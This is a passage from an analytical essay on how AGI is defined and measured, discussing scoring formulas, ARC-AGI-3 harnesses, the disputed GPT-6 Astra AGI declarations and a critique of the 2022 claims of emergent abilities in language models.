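where each x is a domain score between 0 and 1. Setting *p* to 1 gives the ordinary average, and lower values penalise weak domains more heavily. GPT-5 gets 57% with *p* = 1 and about 49% with *p* = 0.5. As *p* approaches zero the formula becomes the geometric mean, and GPT-5 gets nothing, because one of its domain scores is zero.

Each of these formulas gives 100% only when every domain score is perfect, so they all give the same answer about which systems have reached AGI. They differ on how far away a system is. The claim that GPT-5 was 57% of the way to AGI therefore depends as much on the averaging rule as on GPT-5's scores.

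*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that the psychological theory fixes the list of domains, but graders must still choose the weights and the conditions for testing memory. If a system writes notes to a file and reads them again the next day, one grader might give it several points for long-term storage, and another might give it none because the notes compensate for a lack of memory. Hendrycks and colleagues lean towards the stricter view, since they regard very long prompts and external search as workarounds that hide missing memory.

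### Learning efficiency, and ten difficult tasks

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, rejects the idea of adding up skills. In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* he argued that developers can buy skill at almost any task with enough training data, and that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system learns something new. His full definition uses information theory. A simplified version is

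intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [ difficulty of generalising to the task ÷ (prior knowledge + experience) ].

Two systems with equal skill can therefore differ in intelligence if one needed far more practice.

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure this. In the original version, the test-taker must infer the rule behind a few worked examples and apply it to a new case. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet Huxiu, reports that children could solve such puzzles while the contest's prize went unclaimed for five years. In ARC-AGI-3, the current version, the system plays an unfamiliar game with no instructions or stated goal. Testers compare the number of actions it takes with the human median. A system that needs many more actions than people would count as failing.

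Passing a test shows less than failing it. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, cautions that even a near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI. Scores also depend heavily on the harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

More fundamentally, the test measures only part of Chollet's definition. His denominator includes everything a system knew or practised beforehand, but the test counts actions only from the start of the game, and by then a language model has trained on a large part of the internet. The AGI researcher Joscha Bach thinks that a truly intelligent system should not need to read so much. Evolution and years of ordinary life prepare people too, and nobody knows how to measure that preparation and a training corpus on the same scale. Inventing new games is a sensible compromise, because it at least ensures that neither people nor models have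 practised the exact task.

Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, chose ten tasks for a bet on what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of an unfamiliar film, learning a new video game within hours, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert, and making a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery. AGI Society reports that Marcus and Brundage regard success at eight or more as strong evidence that a system's intelligence is general.

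Marcus and Brundage's list of eight tasks is short and public, and it set the standard in advance, which "Sparks of AGI" did not do. They offered the list as a sufficient sign of generality, so a system that managed only five tasks would lose the bet without being shown to lack general intelligence. Almost no human being could pass, since few people have written a prize-worthy book, which is one of the tasks, and fewer still have also made a Nobel-calibre discovery. Judges would still have to agree on what "Nobel-calibre" means and on whether one system must do all eight tasks, since the AGI Society warns against crediting a single system with abilities that several systems have shown between them.

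### One uneven system under several criteria

A hypothetical system outperforms 95% of skilled adults at any mental task it can finish in one session, but keeps nothing from one session to the next. If a tester lists 100 tasks, of which 80 fit into a session and 20 depend on remembering the previous week, the system does worse than everyone on those 20.

A system that exceeds the 90th percentile on most tasks but cannot store new memories would be an Expert AGI under *Levels of AGI*. Hendrycks and colleagues would give it at most 90%, with full marks in nine domains and none for memory storage, so it would not be AGI. Burnell and colleagues would find a significant weakness, since the system is below the human median in memory. It could well earn $100 billion and satisfy the reported contract. Under OpenAI's charter, the answer would depend on how much paid work requires long-term memory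 and on whether physical work such as plumbing counts.

Everyone in this dispute could agree on the result of every test and still disagree about how important lasting memory is to general intelligence. The evidence from humans is mixed. Henry Molaison, who lost the ability to form new lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953, later scored above average on IQ tests but needed care for the rest of his life.

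### Whether generality can be measured

The psychologist Charles Spearman gave an older account of general intelligence in 1904. He noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a single factor, *g*, contributes to performance on all of them. In a typical set of tests, *g* accounts for 40% to 60% of the differences between people's scores.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for the same pattern in language models, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation. This combination, called the first component, accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models with scores on all five of his core benchmarks. If the benchmarks had nothing in common, it would account for about 20%.

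Benchmark scores correlate partly because newer models are generally better than older ones, so any two benchmarks will correlate across several years of releases. Krakauer subtracted the score expected from each model's release date, and the first component still accounted for 77% of the variance. An earlier and much larger study by Ilić and Gignac found 66% across 591 models. They called this general *achievement* because it resembled acquired knowledge and they found little sign of an ability to solve new kinds of problems.

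Krakauer also thinks that the common factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released after September 2024, when models trained for long reasoning arrived. The second figure is based on only four models, and with so few, even unrelated scores would appear to share a large common factor by chance. The decline is therefore still a hypothesis, and Krakauer calls his statistical conclusions provisional.

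*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) covers more recent models but only two benchmarks, one for repairing software and one for graduate-level science questions. Across 34 models from 10 companies, the two scores had a correlation of 0.72, so either score accounts for about half of the variation in the other. Each extra point in software went with 1.15 extra points in science for Google's models but only 0.23 for DeepSeek's, although these slopes come from a handful of releases each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 13 points lower in science than expected from its software score.

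So there is a common factor, although models can still specialise. Its cause is unclear. Some psychologists think that *g* is a real capacity in the brain, while others think it merely summarises many overlapping processes, and Krakauer applies the same distinction to AI. Models could improve together because they train on much the same text. Size could also produce a common factor, just as age makes shoe size and reading ability rise together among schoolchildren, and Krakauer's correction for release date does not remove the effect of size. Kearns found that the dominant factor largely reflects parameter count, and built a statistical model in which size affects abilities and abilities affect scores. In that model the factor disappeared, and the model predicted results on unseen benchmarks better than an alternative based on scaling laws.

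Krakauer wants claims about approaching AGI to be claims about these correlations. That seems mistaken, because a correlation describes a population of models and AGI is supposed to describe one system. If a hundred models scored between 5% and 20% on every benchmark, always in the same order, their scores would have an almost perfect common factor, but none of the models would have general competence. If all hundred scored 100% on every benchmark, their scores wouldn't vary, so there would be no common factor to find.

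Generality is easier to define as breadth, meaning the share of tasks on which a system reaches some standard. Measuring that share requires a defined population of tasks. For four-digit addition, the population is every pair of four-digit numbers. Nobody has a list of everything a mind can do, so every figure for generality depends on which tasks someone chose to list. Benchmark scores can show that one system is broader than another on a given list, and the comparison would be more convincing if it held across several different lists.

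### Whether AGI is a usable concept

Some of the people building these systems have grown dissatisfied with the term "AGI". Sam Altman called it "not a super-useful term" in a CNBC appearance in 2025. The principles he published for OpenAI in April 2026 put less weight on AGI than the 2018 charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers "powerful AI". Huxiu finds the best-known definitions of AGI suspect because they come from people who are trying to build it.

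Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford think that "artificial general intelligence" has a clear meaning and that AI met the definition years ago. They argued in a 2023 essay that the language models of the time were already AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser's September 2026 article for *Scientific American*, explains Agüera y Arcas's view that generality is separate from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general even though they could barely write. He argues that predicting text well requires knowledge of nearly everything people write about, so a system that masters language can take on an open-ended range of requests.

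This position is testable, since a model that failed at everything outside its training would refute it. Its conflict with the 27% that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 comes partly from a difference in criteria. They require a high level in every domain, whereas Agüera y Arcas and Norvig require breadth at any level. Morris and colleagues accommodate both views by calling such systems "Emerging AGI". Ben Goertzel, whose book was the first to have "artificial general intelligence" as its title, says that today's systems still lack a creative spark, and Bach objects to the amount of data and computing power they need. The 2023 essay did not impose these requirements.

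The term "AGI" works as a label for a family of criteria, provided that the speaker says which one. A listener now learns almost nothing from a bare statement such as "this is AGI", which is a reason to abandon the term. But it is worth keeping because several of its definitions are specific enough to test claims against. For example, it was useful to check whether GPT-5 meets the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, and it does not.

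The growing impatience may have arisen because the differences between definitions of AGI matter more as AI systems improve. When systems were far from meeting any of the definitions, these differences were small compared with the progress still needed. They become the main subject of argument once systems satisfy some definitions and fail others. On this view, the present confusion does not show that the concept was always empty. The Microsoft contract fits this pattern. In 2019 Microsoft and OpenAI could leave the judgement to OpenAI's board, by 2025 they wanted a panel of experts, and in 2026 they settled on fixed dates.

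## The AGI declarations of September 2026 and the scores behind them

OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, four months after it and Microsoft took AGI out of their contract. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) quotes his personal view that AGI had arrived, "I do think we're there", though he left others to decide for themselves. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

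Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He had already announced AGI in March, when he pointed to the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw (TechSpot, 2026). OpenAI trained Astra on chips made by Nvidia, so Huang had an interest in making the claim. On the day of his post, OpenAI's chief scientist was calling for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

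The AGI Society examined both statements and found that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes Gary Marcus, who complained within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Anyone checking the claim therefore has to use a criterion from elsewhere and compare Astra's results with it.

### The scores

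OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists results on dozens of tests. The table shows five of them alongside the scores of the company's previous best model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game by playing it | 7.8% (standard harness) | 62.7% (standard harness); 99.9% (OpenAI's adapter) |
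| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems with checkable answers | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Carry out long jobs in ordinary desktop software | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete professional projects on a computer | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Run business processes that span several applications | 18.1% | 41.4% |

These percentages are not on a common scale. The OSWorld figure covers only the part of the test that works without internet access, and it includes partial credit, so it does not mean that Astra finished 72.6% of the tasks. The announcement gives no human scores for the two tests of professional work, so these numbers can't show whether 41.4% is better or worse than an office worker would do. They do show that Astra's performance is uneven, with scores near the maximum on some of the hardest mathematics in any benchmark and far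 below it on business processes.

The improvement over Sol was uneven too. Astra scored 61.2 on an index that the independent tester Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks, compared with 60.9 for Sol and 65.7 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Artificial Analysis found that Astra made things up less often than Sol but did worse on a set of tasks weighted by economic value.

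*Fortune* compared archived copies of the announcement and found that OpenAI had altered five of the published scores after launch. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The FrontierMath score for Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and finally to 83%. OpenAI said that most evaluations carry noise of a few percentage points. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, suspected "benchmaxxing", their word for re-running a test under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI thought it normal for scores to shift in the last hours before a release, and proposed that companies say what changed. Astra leads on FrontierMath by 10 to 20 points, depending on which score is used for Fable 5.1.

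### Two harnesses for one model

The widest gap is between Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, and it has nothing to do with noise. The test combines how many levels a system completes with how many actions it needs. Only actions that change the game count, so a model can think for as long as it likes without penalty. Wasted actions are expensive because, as The Decoder explains, the formula squares the efficiency:

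level score = (human baseline actions ÷ system's actions)².

If the baseline is 20 actions and a system takes 40, it earns 25% for that level. ARC Prize originally took the baseline from the second-best of ten human players. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a later switch to the median player, made because one unusually lucky run could set the baseline. The switch made high scores easier to reach, so scores from before and after it are hard to compare.

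ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the two harnesses differ. The standard one gives every company's model the same minimal interface, with all the information needed to solve a game, but the model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations so that they fit in the context window.

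Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and reasoning effort set to maximum, but 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to *none*. Memory mattered far more than the amount of thinking, at least on these games. Across the runs in which both harnesses solved a game, the adapter also used 49% fewer tokens, because a model that keeps its earlier work does not have to redo it.

Both of Astra's figures are legitimate. The lower one measures how well the model performs when it must select what to remember, and the higher one measures the model together with a memory. TNW went a little too far in crediting the 99.9% to the harness and not the model, because the adapter contains no knowledge of the games and uses features that any of OpenAI's paying developers can switch on. In the earlier argument with OpenAI over Sol's score, Chollet ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but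 accepted general-purpose settings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

The evidence does not support the comparison that spread after the launch, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, because Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness, without the adapter, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large rise. TechRepublic puts the average human tester at 48%. If that figure uses the same scoring rule, Astra beat the average tester even without the adapter.

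### Why a full score would not prove AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its games test a small part of that ability. They are short, behave the same way every time, and have fixed goals, whereas most human work has none of these properties. A system that could not learn such games would clearly fall short of the definition, but learning them doesn't show that a system could learn a job such as managing a building site.

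ARC Prize said this when it launched the test, before any model had scored well, so it did not raise its standard in response to the scores. It also said it was surprised, because it had expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games. With the adapter, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average. It did so by turning each game into a compact set of rules, in a shorthand it made up as it played. ARC Prize called this a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, which Astra did not fully do.

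Astra soon lost its lead. By 20 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic above 97%. If a near-perfect score were enough for AGI, several models from these three companies would now count as AGI. *Results* also lists Astra at 99.95%, which cannot be its standard-harness score, so the other high scores may depend on adapters too.

### Astra against the published criteria

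Astra has arguably shown the sign that Sébastien Bubeck described in 2023, which was a system proving theorems that people did not know how to prove. Mathematicians have long tried to show that prime numbers keep appearing close together no matter how high you count. For more than a decade, the best result was that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 246 of each other. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the bound to 240, and Astra helped lower it to 186.

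Within days of the declarations, OpenAI disclosed a much more famous result, a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. A stronger internal model found the proof, and Astra put it into a form that a computer could check. The AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with the discovery. This distinction matters more for Huang's claim, which was a response to Astra's release, than for Brockman's, since an "era" could include whatever else OpenAI had developed internally.

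*Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, an unsigned web summary, reports that Marcus credited Astra with one or two of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage. The source is weak, but the count is believable because the tasks include a Nobel-calibre discovery. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI.

One would most expect OpenAI to judge AGI by the definition in its charter. GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of economically valuable work, is the test closest to that definition. TechRepublic noticed that OpenAI left GDPval out of Astra's launch materials, so the company's president announced an AGI era without a result on it. The omission doesn't show how Astra would have scored.

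| Criterion | Evidence on Astra at launch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bubeck: prove what people could not | Helped to improve the bound on prime gaps | Arguably met |
| ARC-AGI-3 at human efficiency | 99.9% with adapter, 62.7% without | Met only with adapter |
| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten tasks | One or two, by Marcus's reported count | Not met |
| OpenAI's charter: most economically valuable work | No GDPval score | Not tested |
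| *Levels of AGI*: median skilled adult on most tasks | No such comparison | Not tested |
| Burnell and colleagues: ten faculties against a sample of adults | No such comparison | Not tested |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: full marks in ten domains | No such profile | Not tested |

The criteria in the last three rows are designed to cover intelligence most fully. They also take the most work to apply, and OpenAI had no commercial reason to wait for the results. Even for the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, the AGI Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models.

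Hendrycks and colleagues' judgment of Astra would depend heavily on memory. Earlier models scored zero for storing new memories. Astra can keep searchable notes on a long programming job, but Hendrycks and colleagues regard such aids as workarounds. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman argues that whether a system remembers through its parameters or through a notepad is a detail, as long as it can learn from its user and adapt. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores reflect the same disagreement on a small scale.

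### The argument from hindsight

OpenAI's founders once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but Brockman now thinks it has come in bits and pieces. He expects that people looking back in a few years will date it to "about this time", and perhaps to this model. In the Stratechery interview he gave a wider range, saying that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold".

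This argument has some merit. The lack of a sharp threshold does not refute him, because a concept with vague boundaries can still have clear cases. Nobody can name the day on which a child becomes an adult, yet adults clearly exist, and people often agree on the dates of an era only once it is well under way.

His reason for choosing Astra was its computer use, which he could see as the start of the era, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*. Until recently, programmers had to write a separate connector for each piece of software an AI system would operate. A model that works from the screen, with a mouse and keyboard, can in principle use any program that a person can. This is a better argument for generality than any single benchmark score. People who tried the model early were also impressed. The writers at Latent Space used more than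 20 billion tokens on practical tasks and judged Astra a fully capable AI engineer. Marcus himself thought it looked like a genuine advance, according to a post by gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*.

Even in hindsight, observers can date the arrival of AGI only if they have a criterion for it, and Brockman did not give one. His remark about most people's threshold comes closest, since a pollster could test it, but the poll would measure opinion about AI systems rather than what the systems can do. Siegler doubts that there will be any single moment to look back on.

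Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reported objections from two experts. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said that Astra had not achieved AGI on the public evidence, because no definition or measurement is stable enough to support the judgement. This is a reason to withhold the label, but it is an equally good reason not to say that Astra *lacks* general intelligence. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales made a bolder objection, which can be checked. He said he would "eat my hat" if there were not trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

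### When an ability counts as present

Anyone testing Walsh's prediction would have to decide how reliably a model must succeed at a task before it counts as able to do it. Suppose a tester gives a model 100 questions that any eight-year-old can answer, and the model gets 97 right on a single try. The tester then asks each question in five slightly different wordings, and the model answers all five correctly for only 85 of the questions.

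With a threshold of 95%, this imaginary model counts as able to answer easy questions under one scoring rule but not under the other. A benchmark that counts a model's best result measures the most it can do, while one that requires success every time measures what it can do reliably. OpenAI's table for Astra is closer to the first kind, because it reports the best score at any level of reasoning effort. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% when only one of four attempts had to succeed. If all four had to succeed, the score would be no higher than 88%, and probably lower.

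The right rule depends on how the model is used. A mathematician who can check a proof needs a model to succeed only once, so the ceiling is what counts, which may partly explain why models have done so well in mathematics. An employer who hands over a long job without checking each step needs a high floor. If a job has 50 steps and a model gets each one right 97% of the time, with independent errors and no chance to correct them, it will finish without a mistake about 22% of the time.

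## Evidence from scaling curves: the 2022 claim of emergent abilities

In their 2022 definition of emergence, Wei and colleagues counted a model as having an ability roughly when it scored better than guessing, a lower standard than an employer would set for handing over a 50-step job. On a graph of score against scale, an emergent ability should appear as a line that stays flat near chance up to some critical size and then climbs. They called this a phase transition, a term from physics for changes such as freezing.

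The paper mostly surveys results that other researchers had already published. It covers OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and a series of models from Anthropic. For each test, Wei and colleagues plotted score against training compute, with one point per model. Plotting against parameters gave similar curves.

### Where the jumps appeared

Some of the earliest examples were in arithmetic. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, or about 2 × 10²² FLOPs of training compute. LaMDA models needed about 68 billion parameters and five times as much compute.

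TruthfulQA tests whether a model answers truthfully when many people would repeat a popular falsehood. Its creators chose questions that GPT-3 got wrong, and no GPT-3 model beat chance on them. The smaller Gopher models didn't either, but the largest, with 280 billion parameters, scored more than 20 percentage points above chance.

In the Word in Context test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so guessing gets half the answers right. Given one worked example, neither GPT-3 nor Chinchilla beat chance at any size. The GPT-3 team suspected that the model's design was the problem, and suggested training a model of similar size that could read text in both directions. But PaLM, which reads from left to right like GPT-3, beat chance at 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, about eight times GPT-3's compute. This case supports the claim of unpredictability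 better than any curve does, because experts drew the wrong conclusion from flat results.

Wei and colleagues also call a technique emergent if it helps only above a certain scale. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples in the prompt show intermediate steps before the answer, did not improve LaMDA's results on mathematical word problems until training compute reached about 10²³ FLOPs. A related technique, training a model to write out its working, helped much smaller models with eight-digit addition, starting at 40 million parameters and less than a thousandth of that compute.

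The table shows how far apart the models on either side of a jump can be. The last column comes from the compute figures in the paper's appendix.

| Test and model family | Largest model near chance | First model clearly above | Increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit arithmetic, GPT-3 | 6.7B | 13B | 1.9 times |
| Three-digit arithmetic, LaMDA | 29B | 68B | 5 times |
| Word in Context, PaLM | 62B | 540B | 9 times |
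| TruthfulQA, Gopher | 7.1B | 280B | 43 times |
| MMLU, Chinchilla | 7.1B | 70B | 66 times |

MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. Compute doubles six times between the two Chinchilla models in the last row, with no model in between, so a gradual rise in score would produce the same two points as a sudden jump. Only GPT-3's arithmetic score changed between models of similar size, and the 13-billion-parameter version still got only 8% of three-digit additions right.

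### BIG-bench and the list of 137 abilities

Many of the survey's cases come from BIG-bench, the suite in which Google hid a code to detect contamination. *Artificial Scientific Discovery*, a 2024 thesis by one of the suite's 450 contributors, describes it as 204 tasks from 132 institutions, in subjects from linguistics to mathematics. Performance improved gradually with model size on tasks that relied on knowledge or memory, but it tended to improve suddenly on tasks that had several steps or were scored so that a small mistake could reduce the score to zero.

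The BIG-bench team put numbers on this difference. With a family of models ordered by size, and a "step" defined as the change in score from one model to the next,

breakthroughness = (best score − worst score) ÷ median step

linearity = (best score − worst score) ÷ root-mean-square step.

Both measures ignore the direction of each step and use only its size, but they turn negative if the model with the worst score is larger than the model with the best. Berti and colleagues give the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The range is 85 points and the median step is 10, so breakthroughness is 8.5, while linearity is about 2.1. If the scores had climbed from 5% to 90% in equal steps, both measures would be 3.

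Breakthroughness is unreliable when most of the curve is flat, because the median step is then mostly noise. If five small models alternate between 1% and 2% and a larger one scores 50%, breakthroughness is 49. If the small models alternate between 1% and 1.1% instead, it is 490, although the two graphs would look almost the same. Whether a curve is abrupt can also depend on the random seed, which fixes a training run's random choices. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, got an abrupt curve from one seed and a smooth one from another, with the same data and settings.

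Wei and colleagues relied on judgement instead, and they concede that "near-random" is a potentially subjective standard. Two of them sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand, labelling 67 emergent, 58 smoothly improving and 45 flat, meaning that no model beat chance. The other 40 fitted none of these groups, in a few cases because larger models did worse. They put the task of identifying chemical elements in the smooth group, although Berti and colleagues report that the BIG-bench team had found high breakthroughness on it. The hand-sorted tasks showed no clear pattern by type, and arithmetic, the standard example of emergence, had a relatively low share of emergent tasks.

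Wei later listed these and other cases in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*. The list consists of 67 BIG-bench tasks, 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, seven tasks from individual papers, and 12 techniques for prompting or training. These are not all separate discoveries. For 44 of the MMLU subjects, from astronomy to professional law, the evidence is the same comparison between the 7-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla models. Three-digit addition and subtraction appear twice, once from the GPT-3 paper and once inside a BIG-bench task.

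Seventeen of the BIG-bench entries fit the definition badly, because they show the reverse of what it describes: a smaller model has the ability and larger ones lack it. They are listed under versions of PaLM with 8 or about 62 billion parameters, but GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion had scored near chance on the same tasks. Comparing models only within a family would remove the conflict for most of the 17, but it would not help with the three tasks listed under the 8-billion-parameter model, because there is no smaller PaLM to compare it with.

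### Whether the definition can fail

The definition does exclude the 58 tasks that improved smoothly, but it is vague enough that two careful people could disagree about whether the same curve shows emergence.

The definition's lack of a threshold for "present" matters in borderline cases as well as in arithmetic. GPT-3 scored about 55% on Word in Context when the prompt contained several examples. Wei and colleagues did not count this as success, because it did not seem to come from scale and did not hold up on the official test set. Those reasons are sensible, but they are not part of the definition. Scores on small tests are also noisy. One of the emergent BIG-bench tasks, on logical arguments, has only 32 questions, so one lucky guess raises the score by three points.

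The definition gives no size range for "smaller" models and does not require any particular number of models. With only two models, any task on which the small one guesses and the large one succeeds would qualify. Memorisation could also qualify. Luccioni and Rogers point out that if both models had seen text resembling the test, the larger one would be expected to do better because it can store more of it.

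A stricter criterion might require five model sizes for every tenfold increase in compute, several random seeds at each size, and a few hundred questions. An ability would count as sharply emergent if the average score rose from chance to halfway between chance and a perfect score within a threefold increase in compute. None of the families in the table has enough models to apply this criterion.

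Sun and Wang (2025) studied far more models. According to Berti and colleagues, they analysed 1,186 models from a public leaderboard on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. They found no sharp transition on any of the twelve, and some curves dipped. This is good evidence against a critical size shared by all models, but weaker evidence against jumps within a model family. The trend across all families can look gradual even if one family jumps at 5 billion parameters and another at 20 billion.

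Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, object to the broader claim that further scaling will bring new abilities. They accept that scaling laws are falsifiable, since loss could stop falling as compute grows. But they argue that the claim about new abilities is unfalsifiable because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. They are right about the general forecast, and requiring the abilities to be unpredictable makes the problem worse, because a correct prediction of an ability and the scale at which it appears would show that the ability was predictable.

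The 2022 paper comes closest to a forecast in its list of 45 flat tasks, which Wei and colleagues call candidates for future emergence. One of them is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, the original version of Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles. Later models solved most of these original puzzles, so this ability did appear. But Wei and colleagues did not say at what scale it would, and they allowed that some abilities might never emerge, so continued failure on the puzzles would not have counted against their paper.

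### What Wei and colleagues conceded

The paper's claims are more cautious than its reputation suggests. Wei and colleagues wrote that the scale at which an ability emerges is not fixed, and that better data, a new model design or improved training might produce the ability in a smaller model. For example, training on tasks phrased as instructions at first helped only models with at least 68 billion parameters, but another team soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion. Answering questions in Persian seemed to need PaLM's training data as well as its size.

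"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also concedes that exact-match scoring can hide gradual gains on long answers. To check for these, it measured the LaMDA models' loss on the correct answers to six emergent BIG-bench tasks. On all six, the loss fell as the models got larger, even among models whose scores were still near chance.

Their reply was that emergence also occurs in classification tasks, where the model picks from a few options and there is no long answer to get partly right. MMLU, TruthfulQA and Word in Context are all of this kind. The reply shows that strict marking of long answers cannot be the whole explanation. It does not exclude hidden progress, because accuracy on a multiple-choice question registers only which option comes out on top. If the probability of the right option rises from 5% to 20% while a wrong one stays at 40%, the score does not change. Three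 of the six tasks on which the loss improved were in fact classification tasks. (Critics made much more of this point in 2023, and Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, defended the concept.)

### Smaller models that beat GPT-3

The concession about scale soon proved important. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, February 2023) described a family of models that Meta had trained on much more text than was usual for their size. The 13-billion-parameter model outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most benchmarks, including MMLU. The table also estimates compute with a standard approximation, FLOPs ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens, which closely matches the figures that Wei and colleagues give for GPT-3 and PaLM.

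| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOPs) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 8B | 780 billion | 3.7 × 10²² | 25.4% |
| LLaMA | 6.7B | 1 trillion | 4.0 × 10²² | 35.1% |
| LLaMA | 13B | 1 trillion | 7.8 × 10²² | 46.9% |
| GPT-3 | 175B | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 43.9% |

The 2022 survey gives 175 billion parameters as the size at which MMLU performance emerges in GPT-3. LLaMA scored slightly higher with less than a tenth of the parameters and about a quarter of the compute. Parameter count was therefore a poor axis for comparing models from different developers.

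Compute was a better axis, but still not a good one. The smallest PaLM and the smallest LLaMA have similar parameter counts and used almost the same compute, yet on MMLU PaLM scored at chance (25%) and LLaMA scored ten points higher. Something else must explain the gap, such as the training text or the details of the training method. Some researchers had already plotted scores against a model's error on held-out text. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022), scores on six breakthrough tasks rose steeply once perplexity, a measure computed from this error, fell below 8.

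Within the LLaMA family, MMLU scores rose from 35.1% to 46.9%, 57.8% and 63.4% as the models grew from 7 to 65 billion parameters. The scores did not stay flat at chance before rising, so MMLU performance is not emergent across these four models, though a smaller LLaMA might have scored at chance. The TruthfulQA results also count against emergence. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA gave truthful answers 47% of the time, compared with 28% for GPT-3. However, these were free-form answers marked by another model, while Gopher's jump came on a multiple-choice version, so the LLaMA and Gopher scores are not directly comparable.

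None of this contradicts the 2022 paper, which had allowed for it, but it does change how the paper's table of abilities and scales should be read. Each entry gives the scale at which models built with one developer's methods began to succeed on a particular test. A policymaker who read that scale as the minimum size needed for the ability would have been wrong within a year.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

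Most of the survey's tests put a few worked examples in the prompt. A model might pick up the task from those examples, which is called in-context learning. Lu and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how much ability remained without them. According to Berti and colleagues, the study tested models from the GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon families on 22 tasks. It separated the effect of examples from that of instruction tuning, which is extra training on following requests.

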